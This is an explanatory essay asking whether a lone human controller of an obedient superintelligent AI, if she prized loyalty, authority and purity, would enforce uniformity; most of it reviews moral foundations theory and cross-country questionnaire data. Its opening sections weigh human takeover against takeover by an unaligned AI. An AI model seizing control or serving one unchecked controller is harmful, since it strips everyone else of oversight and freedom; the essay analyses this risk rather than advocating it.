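# Binding moral values and enforced uniformity under a single human controller

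## The question and the ideas behind it

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical AI system that would outperform people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Most writing about its dangers concerns unaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals are not those of its makers or of people in general. But an AI that does what its makers want could also be dangerous if it takes its orders from a single controller, meaning one person, or a small group acting as one, whom nobody else can check.

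Suppose the single controller is neither cruel nor vengeful and sincerely cares about right and wrong. She cares most about loyalty to the group, respect for authority, and purity of body and spirit. Some of the people in her power pray differently or not at all. Others think her country's founding heroes were crooks, marry people she disapproves of, or eat things that disgust her. She could leave them alone or use the AI to make them stop. Would putting those particular values first make her more likely to use the AI this way?

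### The argument from shared human values

The question bears on an argument people make when comparing ways AI could go badly. The argument is that humans of every culture share a core of moral values, so any human controller would hold those values to some degree, while an unaligned AI might hold none of them. Any human controller, or nearly any, would therefore be preferable to an unaligned AI.

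Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, grants something close to the first premise: most people like "normal human things like happiness, games, love, pleasure, and friendships". He still leans towards the opposite conclusion, largely because of how people behave and which of them seize power. When the piece was discussed on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled that several people there had already considered the question and judged human takeover probably better in expectation (averaged over the possible outcomes). This recollection shows that some people hold the view, though not how common it is. By contrast, Joe Carlsmith's essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* describes a drift in thinking about AI risk towards the view that humans, too, should not be trusted to remake the universe according to their values.

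Few would dispute that people agree on some very basic values. *Aligned to whom?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, points out that people disagree enormously about right and wrong, religion and social norms, but that most agree the destruction of all life on Earth would be bad. If an unaligned AI would kill everyone, that much agreement is enough to favour almost any human controller over it. But we can infer almost nothing from it about what life under that controller would be like. Anyone who finds the argument reassuring about that must also assume, usually without saying so, that a person who shares our values would arrange the world in a way we could live with.

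Loyalty, authority and purity are a problem for that further premise. Soldiers in opposing armies may value loyalty equally, but they interpret it differently, and neither would want to serve the other's flag. People can also interpret a value the same way but weigh it differently. A young woman may value respect for her parents but rank it well below choosing her own husband, while a controller who shares all her values ranks the two the other way round. Care for others is perhaps a little different, since someone who wants you not to suffer wants something you mostly want too, although people have also imposed a good deal on one another out of kindness. What loyalty and purity require depends on local things, such as a particular nation or its foods, and an outsider has no special reason to want it.

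Not everyone in a culture wants its traditional morality, either. *Moral lives across cultures* describes people who argue about the meaning of their shared experience, criticise the norms they grew up with, and at times resist or subvert them. A controller who enforced only her own country's traditional morality would still be forcing it on some of her compatriots.

### Moral foundations theory

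Moral foundations theory is psychologists' attempt to identify the moral concerns people share and explain how such different moralities can grow out of them. According to the theory, moral judgement draws on a few intuitive concerns that all societies have but weight differently.

The question comes partly from anthropology. In the 1980s Richard Shweder and his colleagues set out to test theories of moral development that American psychologists had built by questioning children about dilemmas. Shweder's *Culture and moral development* (online edition, 2012) reports their interviews with adults and with children aged five to thirteen. They interviewed Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in the Indian state of Orissa, and Judeo-Christian families in Hyde Park, a secular university neighbourhood of Chicago. Psychologists at the time tended to separate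 morality, which concerned harm and justice, from convention, which covered such things as food and haircuts. People in Bhubaneswar did not divide the two this way. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, recounts that Brahmans there thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, though neither act is disrespectful to the father in Western cultures. (WEIRD is short for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, a description of the societies that supply most of psychology's research subjects.)

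Shweder later sorted moral concerns into three "ethics". An ethic of autonomy protects individuals and their rights, an ethic of community concerns the duties that go with a person's place in a family or group, and an ethic of divinity concerns the sacred and the purity of body and soul. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who also spent three months doing research in India, formed a similar impression from his reading and fieldwork. In an interview in Pacific Standard's *Big Ideas in Social Science*, he recalled that certain moral patterns were recognizable all around the world, but that the complete morality was often unique to its place.

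The founding paper, Haidt and Craig Joseph's *Intuitive ethics* (2004), took a position between two older ones. Empiricists think that children learn all of morality from the people around them, while nativists think that evolution built knowledge of fairness, harm and authority into the mind. Haidt and Joseph proposed that people come prepared to learn some moral reactions much more easily than others, just as children readily learn to fear snakes but hardly ever learn to fear flowers. On this account, people are born with a readiness to feel a flash of approval or disapproval at certain social events. The reasons come afterwards, and each culture builds the virtues it teaches on top of these flashes.

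To find out which events set off the flashes, Haidt and Joseph examined five works by other scholars: two on what is universal in human life, two on what varies between cultures, and one on the building blocks of morality in other primates. They listed the situations that, according to these works, people or chimpanzees judge good or bad, and counted how many of the works mentioned each. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Haidt and Joseph added purity as a fourth foundation, based on research into disgust. Loyalty to one's own group, now a standard part of the theory, appeared only in a footnote as the best candidate for a fifth.

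A tally over five works is a sensible way to find candidate foundations, but it is weak evidence that any of them is universal. The theory's proponents later set out stricter criteria. As Atari and colleagues list them, a foundation should be common in people's judgements of third parties, produce automatic feelings, show signs of innate preparedness, fit an existing evolutionary model, and be culturally ubiquitous, "though not necessarily" universal. So even the theory that most supports the idea of shared human values backs a cautious form of it. Atari and colleagues call the foundations universally available and contextually variable, and a concern that is available to everyone may still matter little to some people.

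The standard form of the theory has five foundations. Care explains the distress people feel at a photograph of someone clubbing a baby seal. Fairness explains their anger at a cheating spouse or a vending machine that keeps their money (both are Haidt and Joseph's examples). Loyalty explains the contempt fans feel for a supporter who changes sides in a bad season. Authority explains why a class goes quiet when a pupil shouts at a teacher. Purity explains why American college students feel disgust and disapproval at a story about someone who eats a dead pet dog, even though they struggle to say what was wrong with it.

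Psychologists divide the five moral foundations into two groups. In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they generally concern the protection and fair treatment of individuals. They call loyalty, authority and purity the binding foundations because these underlie moral systems that bind people into larger groups and institutions. Loyalty supports patriotism and a sense of "us" against "them", authority covers traditions and social order, and purity covers moral disgust and the idea of the body as a temple. They add that the labels are not absolute, since people can care for a group and a hermit's purity may concern only himself. Atari and colleagues have since split fairness into equality, which means the same share for each person, and proportionality, which means rewards that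 match what each person put in.

Binding foundations were deliberately included to correct an omission. In *The New Synthesis in Moral Psychology* (2007), Haidt complains that researchers had treated morality as a matter of harm and fairness and had neglected its collective and religious parts. People may make a similar omission when they say that human values are much the same everywhere and have in mind kindness and fair dealing. If Haidt is right, these shared values also include deference to superiors and disgust at pollution.

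### How one intuition becomes many rules

The mourning rules of Bhubaneswar show how a shared intuition can produce a rule that most of the world would find baffling. Haidt and Joseph distinguish what a moral reaction evolved to handle from what triggers it now. For purity, the original triggers were sources of infection, such as rotting corpses, excrement and scavenging animals. People in Chicago recoil from a corpse as people in Bhubaneswar do. Many cultures have elaborated that recoil into rules about diet, washing, sex and the handling of the dead. The Brahmins of Bhubaneswar also believe in death pollution, and they ban meat and haircuts while it lasts because these would violate purity. Nobody could deduce that ban from disgust alone, and someone who feels the disgust but doesn't share the tradition has no reason to obey it.

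Haidt and Joseph write that cultures also diverge by relying on some foundations more than others and by grounding the same virtue differently. Loyalty to friends rests on reciprocity, for example, while loyalty to a general rests on hierarchy, and honour can mean a man's integrity or a woman's chastity. Cultures combine virtues too, as in the old Arab ideal of *hamasa*, which included bravery in battle, patience in misfortune, persistence in revenge and protection of the weak. Haidt and Joseph call the results "incommensurable moralities", built on shared intuitions.

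They also give a darker example, in which an adult teaches children cruelty towards a class of people by appealing to their moral intuitions, saying that the group is dirty or that it cheats. They note that Hitler used both claims against the Jews. This is an illustration, not a finding, but it counts against inferring that we would be safe with someone because she has the same moral intuitions as the rest of us. The example involves fairness as well as purity, so the individualizing foundations don't guarantee safety either.

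### Religion, ideology and way of life

Enforced uniformity is the use of power to make everyone follow one religion, one ideology or one way of life. A controller who wanted religious uniformity might close every place of worship except those of her own faith and have all children learn its creed. Ideological uniformity concerns political belief and need not involve religion. Everyone must profess the approved doctrine about the nation and its leaders, and nobody may publish criticism of it. Purity can play a part even here, since Haidt and Joseph list taboo ideas, such as communism and racism, as modern triggers of the reaction that corpses once set off.

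Uniformity of lifestyle regulates conduct but not belief. If the mourning rules of Bhubaneswar were law in Chicago, a bereaved son could believe anything he liked about death as long as he ate no meat and didn't get a haircut for ten days. The three kinds of uniformity will often occur together in practice, but they need not. For example, a controller who cared a great deal about authority and very little about purity might allow any diet but forbid dissent.

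### Five steps from a value to its imposition

Nothing in the Brahmins' view of mourning implies that any of them want inspectors in Chicago barbershops. To get from a moral conviction to that kind of outcome, five things have to be true of the same person:

1. She holds the binding values and puts them first.
2. She wants them enforced, with penalties for those who break the rules.
3. She wants them enforced on outsiders, who never belonged to her group or accepted its ways.
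4. She becomes the single controller.
5. She has the means to make everyone comply.

Many people stop at the first step. Someone can keep a strict religious diet for life without wanting a neighbour fined for eating pork. Others stop at the second step, wanting strict enforcement within their own community but having no interest in how foreigners live. *Aligned to whom?* in effect denies the last two steps, because it holds that creating a superintelligence does not give the creator command of it; the superintelligence simply "has a planet". If that is right, both the worry about a domineering controller and the hope for a benign one are unfounded.

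The worry requires all five steps, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them. Its probability is that of the first step, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. With an invented figure of 60 per cent for every step, the product is about 8 per cent. Evidence that a step is unlikely makes the total small, while weak evidence for a step only leaves the total uncertain. A low total would not mean that enforced uniformity is improbable, since a controller might impose it for the sake of other values or for no moral reason.

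The words "given the first" matter because the same people may hold both wishes. Suppose that one person in ten wants strict enforcement and one in ten wants the rules to cover outsiders. One person in a hundred wants both if the wishes are unrelated, but as many as one in ten does if they always occur together. The same goes for the fourth step, because the person who ends up in sole command of a superintelligent AI is unlikely to be a random draw from the population, and whatever helps someone get there may go together with a taste for making others conform.

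The number of steps in dispute also depends on the question. Estimating how likely this future is requires multiplying the probabilities of all five steps. But comparing a human controller with an unaligned AI already assumes a scenario in which a human controls an AI that obeys, which grants the fourth step and most of the fifth. The remaining questions are whether a person who has gained that kind of power puts loyalty, authority and purity first, wants them enforced, and wants them enforced on everybody.

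## How loyalty, authority and purity vary between countries

Psychologists mostly measure how much people value loyalty, authority and purity by asking them. Since 2011 the usual tool has been the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1), and a revised version (MFQ-2) followed in 2023. The answers suggest that people in some countries care much more about these values, especially purity, than people in others. The answers are less reliable for estimating the size of these differences, and very little help in predicting what a person would do with power.

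### What the questionnaires ask

MFQ-1 has thirty scored items in two halves, each with three items per foundation. In the first half, people rate how relevant certain considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. These include whether someone was cruel (care) and whether someone acted in a way God would approve of (purity). In the second half, people agree or disagree with moral statements. For example, "I am proud of my country's history" measures loyalty, and "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed" measures purity.

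For MFQ-2, Atari and colleagues dropped the relevance ratings, which had made the scales less consistent, and wrote 116 new statements. They cut these to 36 through rounds of testing in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China, followed by a larger survey in nineteen other countries. Six statements measure each of the six foundations, which include equality and proportionality in place of fairness. People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well), and their score for a foundation is the average of its six ratings.

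Many of the eighteen binding statements concern the respondent's own values, such as believing that chastity or obedience to parents is an important virtue. A few concern disapproval of others, such as being upset when people swear freely or have no loyalty to their country. Several are about how other people should behave, such as "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon" and a statement that children should learn loyalty to their country. None of the eighteen mentions a law, a penalty or any other compulsion. The only statement about punishment in MFQ-2 is about feeling good when cheaters get caught and punished, and it belongs to proportionality.

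Someone could therefore give all eighteen statements a 5 and still not want the police to enforce any of them. A high score is evidence that a person holds the binding values, which is the first of the five steps, but it is almost no evidence that they want those values enforced, which is the second.

The questionnaire might have been more informative about this if it had kept two statements from the original pool, which Atari and colleagues list in their supplement. One was "People who betray their group should get kicked out of the group", and the other was about liking it when rebels face the consequences of their actions. The team kept both in the first round of cuts but dropped them in the second, when it removed items because of their wording, their overlap with others or the pattern of answers.

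The labels "loyalty" and "purity" are also broader than what the final items mostly measure. An item's loading is a number that shows how closely it tracks its foundation, where 0 means not at all and values near 1 mean very closely. In the nineteen-country survey, the three loyalty items about one's country had loadings between .70 and .83, while the items about one's community and about sports teams had loadings between .10 and .37. The three purity items with the highest loadings were about chastity, virginity before marriage and unease at an acquaintance's harmless sexual fetish. The other three, about swearing, natural medicines and the body as a temple, had loadings below .30.

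A loyalty score largely measures patriotism, and a purity score depends heavily on attitudes to sex. None of the purity items is about forbidden food or the treatment of the dead. A Brahmin in Bhubaneswar who would never eat meat while mourning his father might get an unremarkable purity score.

### Averages in nineteen countries

Atari and colleagues ran the nineteen-country survey in May 2021 with 3,902 people, a little over 200 in each country. A commercial firm recruited them online and aimed for a spread of ages, genders and political views in each country. Nobody from a traditional small-scale society took part, and respondents needed enough education to complete an online survey. The survey was in English in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and in French in Belgium and Switzerland, which excluded many people in those countries.

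These are the average scores in nine of the countries, on the scale from 1 to 5:

| Country | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.24 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| Mexico | 3.77 | 3.78 | 3.94 | 2.81 |
| New Zealand | 3.84 | 3.22 | 3.48 | 2.58 |
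| Ireland | 4.01 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Across all nineteen countries, purity ranges from 2.51 in Ireland to 4.19 in Egypt, loyalty from 2.66 in Japan to 4.42 in Egypt, and authority from 2.67 in Japan to 4.21 in Nigeria. Japan accounts for much of the range in loyalty and authority. Without it, the range for authority shrinks from about 1.5 points to 0.7, roughly the same as the range for care, and the range for loyalty shrinks from about 1.8 to 1.2. The range for purity stays at about 1.7. On these figures, countries differ a lot over purity, a fair amount over loyalty and, outside Japan, less over authority.

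The gap of 1.68 points in purity between Egypt and Ireland is about 2.1 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the national average. For purity it is 0.63 in Egypt and 0.93 in Ireland, which combine to about 0.79. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Egyptian respondent would score higher than a randomly chosen Irish one about 93 times in 100. The equivalent gap for care is only about half a standard deviation.

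Even so, a person's country is an unreliable guide to their values. On the same assumption, about three or four in a hundred Irish respondents value purity more than the average Egyptian does. About one in nine New Zealanders exceeds Egypt's average for loyalty, which is the highest of the nineteen countries. People in the same country also differ along political lines. A single controller from a country with low averages could still have very high scores.

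### Care and the binding foundations rise together

Countries with higher average scores for loyalty, authority and purity also tend to score higher for care, which is concern about suffering. Egypt has the highest average for care, loyalty and purity, while Japan has the lowest for care, loyalty and authority. Across the nineteen national averages, the correlation between care and purity is about .7, and between care and loyalty it is above .8. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) Leaving out Japan changes these figures but not the pattern.

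The division of morality into one block of care and fairness and another of the binding foundations may apply mainly to Americans. When Atari and colleagues analysed the answers of more than 260,000 Americans to MFQ-1, care and fairness were almost completely separate from loyalty, authority and purity. With MFQ-2, all six foundations formed a single cluster in sixteen of the nineteen countries. The exceptions were Ireland, New Zealand and Peru, and in Peru equality and purity formed an unusual pair. In the less WEIRD countries, care tended to be more strongly linked to the other foundations.

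This bears on the first step because the worry is about a controller who puts the binding values ahead of other values. Purity does not average higher than care in any of the nineteen countries. Loyalty or authority averages higher than care in five (Egypt, the United Arab Emirates, Mexico, Colombia and Peru), but never by more than 0.2 of a point. So the survey shows no sign of a whole population that prizes obedience or chastity and is indifferent to suffering.

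This is only limited reassurance. It is easier to agree that caring for people who have suffered is a virtue than to agree that one admires people who remain virgins until marriage, so the care and purity scales are not equally demanding. A person can also give every statement a 5, because the questionnaire doesn't require anyone to choose between values. A controller would often have to choose, and two people with identical scores might choose differently.

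### Cultural distance and religion

Atari and colleagues compared the scores with an index of how far each country's culture is from that of the United States, on which 0 means identical. New Zealand is the nearest at .053 and Egypt the furthest at .234. The correlation with this distance was .43 for purity, .25 for loyalty, .18 for proportionality, .16 for care and .15 for authority. Purity is therefore the foundation on which less WEIRD populations differ most. The weak correlation for authority gives little support to the common view that people in the East and South are more deferential.

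The index was available for only fourteen of the countries. The missing countries include Ireland, which has the lowest purity score, and Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya, which have high ones. The index also measures how far a country is from the United States but not in which direction. Japan and Nigeria are almost equally far from the United States, at .115 and .130, but they are near opposite ends of the table on loyalty and authority.

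Differences by religion were larger. Atari and colleagues compared 1,803 Christians, 909 Muslims and 815 people with no religion:

| Group | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 4.18 | 4.16 | 4.03 | 3.94 |
| Christians | 4.03 | 3.85 | 3.95 | 3.21 |
| No religion | 3.72 | 3.19 | 3.26 | 2.45 |

Differences between the three groups accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation in purity, 24 per cent in loyalty and 22 per cent in authority, but only 8 per cent in care. Muslims and Christians scored almost the same on authority, and the main gap was between believers and everyone else.

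Religion and nationality are hard to separate in these samples. Judging by the make-up of the national samples, about five in six Muslim participants lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates. Their high scores might reflect Islam, or something else those four countries have in common.

Atari and colleagues conclude that moral values differ more between religious groups than between countries, because in one of their models the spread was 2.16 between religious groups and only 0.36 between countries. But that model seems to be about self-rated religiosity. One of the three groups was people with no religion, who almost by definition rate themselves as less religious than believers do, so the comparison is weak evidence about moral values.

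In the same model, purity had by far the strongest link with being religious, even after allowing for people's country and affiliation. Authority and loyalty had much weaker links, and care had a slight negative one. MFQ-2's purity items do not mention God, so the wording alone cannot explain this. A controller who put purity first would probably be religious, but she would not necessarily want religious law.

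### How a questionnaire can create a false difference

All these comparisons assume that a score of 4 from someone in Cairo means the same as a score of 4 from someone in Dublin. This assumption is justified if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which means that it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups.

Suppose people in two countries care equally about purity, and a purity scale has two items, one about chastity and one about natural medicines. In the first country, the average answer to both items is 3, so the purity score is 3. In the second country, many of the pills on sale are counterfeit, so people recommend natural medicines for practical reasons. Their average answer is 4 on that item and 3 on chastity, which gives a purity score of 3.5. The counterfeit pills caused the half-point difference, which could be mistaken for a difference in morals.

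In the statistical model behind such scales, the expected answer to an item is:

answer = intercept + loading × strength of the concern

The intercept is the expected answer from someone whose concern for purity is zero. If the strength of that concern is 2 and the loading is 1 in both countries, an intercept of 1 gives an answer of 3 in the first country, and an intercept of 2 gives an answer of 4 in the second. The answers differ only because the intercepts differ, for a reason unrelated to purity.

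Researchers test for invariance in three stages, checking first that the same items group together in every country, then that the loadings are equal, and then that the intercepts are equal. The third stage is needed to compare national averages, but not to find out whether religious people score higher on purity in both countries.

### The older questionnaire

MFQ-1 has a poor record on these tests. In one of the hardest, 8,055 people in 27 countries, recruited through universities and colleges, answered a 20-item short form. In each of the first nine countries, the five-foundation statistical model produced an impossible correlation, above 1, between at least two foundations. That usually means the answers do not separate into five distinct foundations. A modified model ran in six of the next nine countries, but it fitted the answers much worse once the analysts required the intercepts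 to be equal across countries. Atari and colleagues cite this test as evidence that the short form cannot support comparisons between countries.

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, tested a short form of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 30 societies and concluded that the five foundations hold up in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures.

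Part of the disagreement may come from the questionnaire items used. Atari and colleagues describe the test as using the 20-item form, but *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) lists only the 15 relevance ratings. In that paper's table of earlier studies, the five-foundation model fits the relevance ratings alone better than the full questionnaire. The way countries are grouped also matters. Doğruyol and colleagues compared WEIRD with non-WEIRD societies, which puts countries as different as Japan and Nigeria in the same group, whereas the 27-country analysis first had to fit the model in each country separately.

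The two findings are also less opposed than they look. Doğruyol and colleagues found the same five groups of items in both kinds of society, but with different loadings. This reasonably supports the idea that there are five foundations, but it doesn't justify saying that one country's average for purity is higher than another's.

Zakharin and Bates doubt that five is the right number of moral foundations. Using five datasets with 11,496 people in total, they first confirmed that none of the earlier models fitted MFQ-1 well, and then built one that did. Their model kept care and fairness unchanged but replaced the three binding foundations with five. Loyalty split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, purity split into bodily purity and sanctity, and authority narrowed to respect for hierarchy. The model fitted again in four further samples, including people from the United States,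 Australia and China, which is better support than most such models get. It may not apply to MFQ-2, although there too the items about one's country are distinct from the other loyalty items.

The split matters for enforced uniformity because the five parts would lead a controller to want different things, which a single score for "the binding foundations" can't show. A controller devoted to her clan might give all the good jobs to her cousins and not care how anyone else prays. One devoted to her country might want every child to salute its flag. Sanctity seems most likely to lead to religious uniformity, and bodily purity to rules about sex and diet.

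### How well the newer questionnaire does

MFQ-2 improves on MFQ-1. The same six groups of items appeared in all nineteen countries, and Atari and colleagues judge that their model fitted well. The model scored .896 on one common index of fit, where 1 is perfect. This is better than most results for MFQ-1 but below the .95 threshold that critics applied to that questionnaire.

Exactly equal intercepts are almost unattainable with so many countries. Atari and colleagues therefore used alignment, a method that tolerates some unequal intercepts as long as most are nearly the same. As a rule of thumb, comparisons become unsafe when more than 25 per cent of intercepts are unequal. The share of unequal intercepts was 5.3 per cent for care, 11.4 for proportionality, 16.7 for authority, 21.9 for equality, 24.6 for loyalty and 39.5 for purity.

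Each foundation has six items, tested in nineteen countries, which makes 114 intercepts. Loyalty passed with 28 unequal intercepts, but 29 would have exceeded the limit. Purity clearly failed, with 45, and Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing its averages. They attribute the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but by their own count those two countries account for only ten of the 45. The worst item was about treating the body as a temple, which people in different countries apparently interpret differently.

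Purity shows the most striking differences between countries, but comparisons of it are also the least reliable. Countries differ much less on care, which can be compared most reliably.

Large gaps between countries are still meaningful despite the failure. At the average rate, unequal intercepts would affect two or three of the six purity items in each country. To produce the whole gap between Egypt and Ireland, they would have to shift answers to those items by about two points each, half the length of the scale, and always upwards in Egypt and downwards in Ireland. A second check on the alignment, which measures how nearly invariant the intercepts are overall, gave purity .989 out of 1. It is reasonable to believe that the Egyptian respondents value purity more than the Irish ones, but the figure of 2.1 standard deviations is much less reliable. Small gaps, such as that between Belgium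 (3.01) and Colombia (2.98), are not evidence of a difference.

### People who agree with everything

The alignment method can detect an item that works differently in one country, but not a habit of giving higher or lower answers to all the items alike, which looks the same in the statistics as a real difference in values.

There are signs of such a habit. Japan has the lowest average on five of the six scales, and Egypt has the highest on five. The Japanese may care less than everyone else about suffering, equality, merit, country and parents, or they may just be reluctant to choose "describes me extremely well", while Egyptians are not. Psychologists call such tendencies response styles. One of them is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, and Zakharin and Bates's model for MFQ-1 includes a factor for it.

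MFQ-2 has little protection against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, because agreeing with any of its 36 statements raises the score. The original pool also included statements that would have lowered the score, such as one about liking people who don't have much respect for authority, so agreement with these would have offset agreement with the rest.

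A crude way to allow for response style is to subtract each country's average over all six scales from its score on each one, which shows what its people rate higher or lower than the rest. On the published averages, this halves the purity gap between Egypt and Ireland, to about 0.8 of a point. Japan, which had one of the lowest purity scores, ends up close to Egypt. The adjustment also reverses the order of Egypt and Ireland on authority, because the Irish rate authority slightly above their own overall average and the Egyptians rate it level with theirs.

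The subtraction may well remove a real difference along with the response style, if Egyptians do feel more strongly about all six foundations. But it suits the question about a controller's priorities, because a person who puts purity first rates it above their other values, whether or not they rate it higher than foreigners do. After the subtraction, the evidence that Egyptians put purity ahead of their other values is weak, but there is still evidence that the Irish put it well behind theirs.

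### Disputes about which concerns belong on the list

Researchers who start with a fixed list of foundations can miss those that aren't on it. Atari, Graham and Dehghani (2020), in *Foundations of morality in Iran*, tested MFQ-1 there and interviewed Iranians about their moral values. They concluded that Iran has an additional foundation, *qeirat*, which Atari and colleagues later mention under honour as a candidate foundation. MFQ-1 failed all three stages of the invariance test in a comparison with Americans, and its statement about acts being wrong because they are unnatural was hard to translate. Neither questionnaire has a scale for honour, although a controller who cared about it above all might impose a good deal on other people.

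The main rival theory is Curry and colleagues' morality as cooperation, which they tested in 60 societies. It lists seven moral concerns: family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. Family and group are close to loyalty, and respect is close to authority, but nothing on the list is close to purity. According to Zakharin and Bates, Curry and colleagues regard both purity and care as outside morality proper. Atari and colleagues object that purity should have been included because it is an important foundation and one of the less WEIRD ones.

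The dispute affects the argument from shared human values, because a list without purity omits the concern on which countries seem to differ most and so makes human morality look more uniform. But leaving purity off the list doesn't change what people believe. Egyptians who think chastity is a virtue would still think so, and a controller who agreed with them could still try to make it compulsory.

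## Loyalty, authority and purity on the political left and right

People in the same country also disagree about loyalty, authority and purity, roughly along left-right lines. Haidt and Jesse Graham drew attention to this in 2007 by applying moral foundations theory to the "culture war" between American conservatives and liberals (in American usage, the left). Two years later, Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek supported this with large surveys. They claimed that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives give all five foundations roughly equal weight.

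Finding out a person's politics is much easier than getting her to fill in a questionnaire, particularly if she is famous. If the claim holds, her politics would be a clue to the first of the five steps, which is whether she holds the binding values and puts them first.

### The original finding

The scores below come from one of the 2009 surveys, whose respondents were Americans who visited a research website. Graham and colleagues reprinted them in their 2012 study of moral stereotypes. The scale runs from 0 to 5, and each score is the average of the two halves of MFQ-1.

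| Foundation | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| Fairness | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Loyalty | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Authority | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Purity | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The liberals rate care and fairness about a point and a half above loyalty, authority and purity. The conservatives' scores are nearly level, apart from loyalty, which is lower. So the average conservative in this survey values authority about as much as care, and does not put the binding foundations first. Presumably she will at least sometimes side with a person who is suffering, even against a rule she respects.

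People on the political left and right differ least on loyalty. Their average ratings were only 0.12 of a point apart when they judged how relevant loyalty is to right and wrong, and 0.47 apart when they agreed or disagreed with statements about it. They differ most on purity, which is also where countries differ most.

Evidence for the general pattern also comes from measures other than MFQ-1. Graham and colleagues cite studies that found it in how unwilling people were to violate a foundation for money, how they told their life stories, how their facial muscles moved, and the wording of sermons from liberal and conservative churches.

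### How big the difference is

*Moral foundations and political orientation*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, combined the results of studies in which people had filled in MFQ-1 and placed themselves on a political scale. According to Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, the meta-analysis covered 89 samples with 226,674 people and broadly confirmed the original finding. It also gave some reason to discount the older figures, because the gap between left and right was wider in samples from YourMorals, the website that supplied much of the early data, than in samples from any other source.

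More than half of those samples were American. Castilla-Estévez therefore ran a second meta-analysis for the rest of the world, with 96,851 people from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Being on the right correlated .39 with authority, .36 with purity and .28 with loyalty. The correlations with care (−.15) and fairness (−.24) were negative. Castilla-Estévez describes these effects as quite similar in size to those found in 2021.

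A correlation of .39 means that if two people are picked at random from the same sample, the more right-wing one will value authority more about 63 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. For loyalty the figure is about 59. Both figures assume that the scores follow a bell curve. Psychologists count these as medium-sized effects, but anyone who used them to guess a stranger's values would often be wrong.

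Atari and colleagues asked respondents in nineteen countries to place themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right, then used a statistical model to predict that placement from all six MFQ-2 scores at once. The coefficients for the binding foundations were 0.55 for authority, 0.24 for loyalty and 0.13 for purity.

If two Kenyans have the same scores on everything except authority, where one averages 3 and the other 4, the model predicts that the second will be 0.55 points further to the right on the ten-point scale. If the second also scored a point higher on loyalty and on purity, the gap would grow to 0.92 points. The coefficient for equality is −0.57, about the same size as the one for authority but in the opposite direction, so a person's views on equal incomes are as good a guide to their politics as their views on obedience.

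The coefficient for purity measures only what purity adds once the model accounts for a person's other scores. People who value purity tend to value authority and loyalty as well, so the coefficient doesn't mean that left and right hardly differ over chastity. It is also imprecise, since the data are compatible with anything from about 0.01 to 0.25.

Atari and colleagues also tested whether the relationship between political position and moral values changes at the extremes. It doesn't for loyalty and authority, so there is no sign in this survey that deference rises again on the far left.

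### Left and right outside the United States

The difference between left and right is fairly consistent in direction across countries but varies in size. The 2021 meta-analysis found a wider gap in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries it covered. In Castilla-Estévez's data, political orientation was more strongly related to authority in countries with egalitarian values, and less strongly related to purity in countries with traditional values. The gap also tended to be smaller in samples that leaned right overall.

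Culture explains less of this than one might expect. None of the seventeen cultural measures that Castilla-Estévez tried helped predict the correlation for loyalty, but the choice of questionnaire made a good deal of difference. The correlation for purity was about .2 higher in samples that answered the full thirty-item MFQ-1 than in samples that used another scale. Part of the worldwide data also comes from YourMorals, an American website where people answered in English wherever they lived, so its respondents from a country like Morocco are probably not typical of that country.

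The labels "left" and "right" are also a problem because political divisions differ between countries. Castilla-Estévez notes that the main division in the former Soviet bloc generally separates nationalist and socialist positions from liberal and globalist ones, and that in Muslim countries and Israel it often follows religion. A nationalist who wants a generous welfare state may not know which end of the scale to choose.

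Knowing someone's politics also isn't enough to know where the middle of her country lies. Egypt and Ireland differ so much on purity that an Egyptian on the left could easily care more about it than an Irish conservative does.

### Liberals who feel at one with their country

Some people on the left score as high on the binding foundations as people on the right. Talaifar and Swann (2019), in *Deep Alignment with Country Shrinks the Moral Gap Between Conservatives and Liberals*, attribute this to identity fusion, a visceral feeling of oneness with a group. They surveyed 919 Americans online in three rounds between 2015 and 2017, using MFQ-1 and statements such as "I am one with the United States".

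Conservatives scored well above liberals on the binding foundations among people who felt little fusion with the country, but the gap disappeared among the strongly fused. On a scale from 1 to 6, strongly fused liberals averaged 4.39, strongly fused conservatives 4.40, and conservatives as a whole 4.05. Politics alone accounted for 21 per cent of the variation in binding scores, while politics and fusion together accounted for 39 per cent.

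The result hardly changed when Talaifar and Swann left out the five items that mention the country, society or the military. This weakens the objection that the result is circular because MFQ-1 itself asks about pride in one's country.

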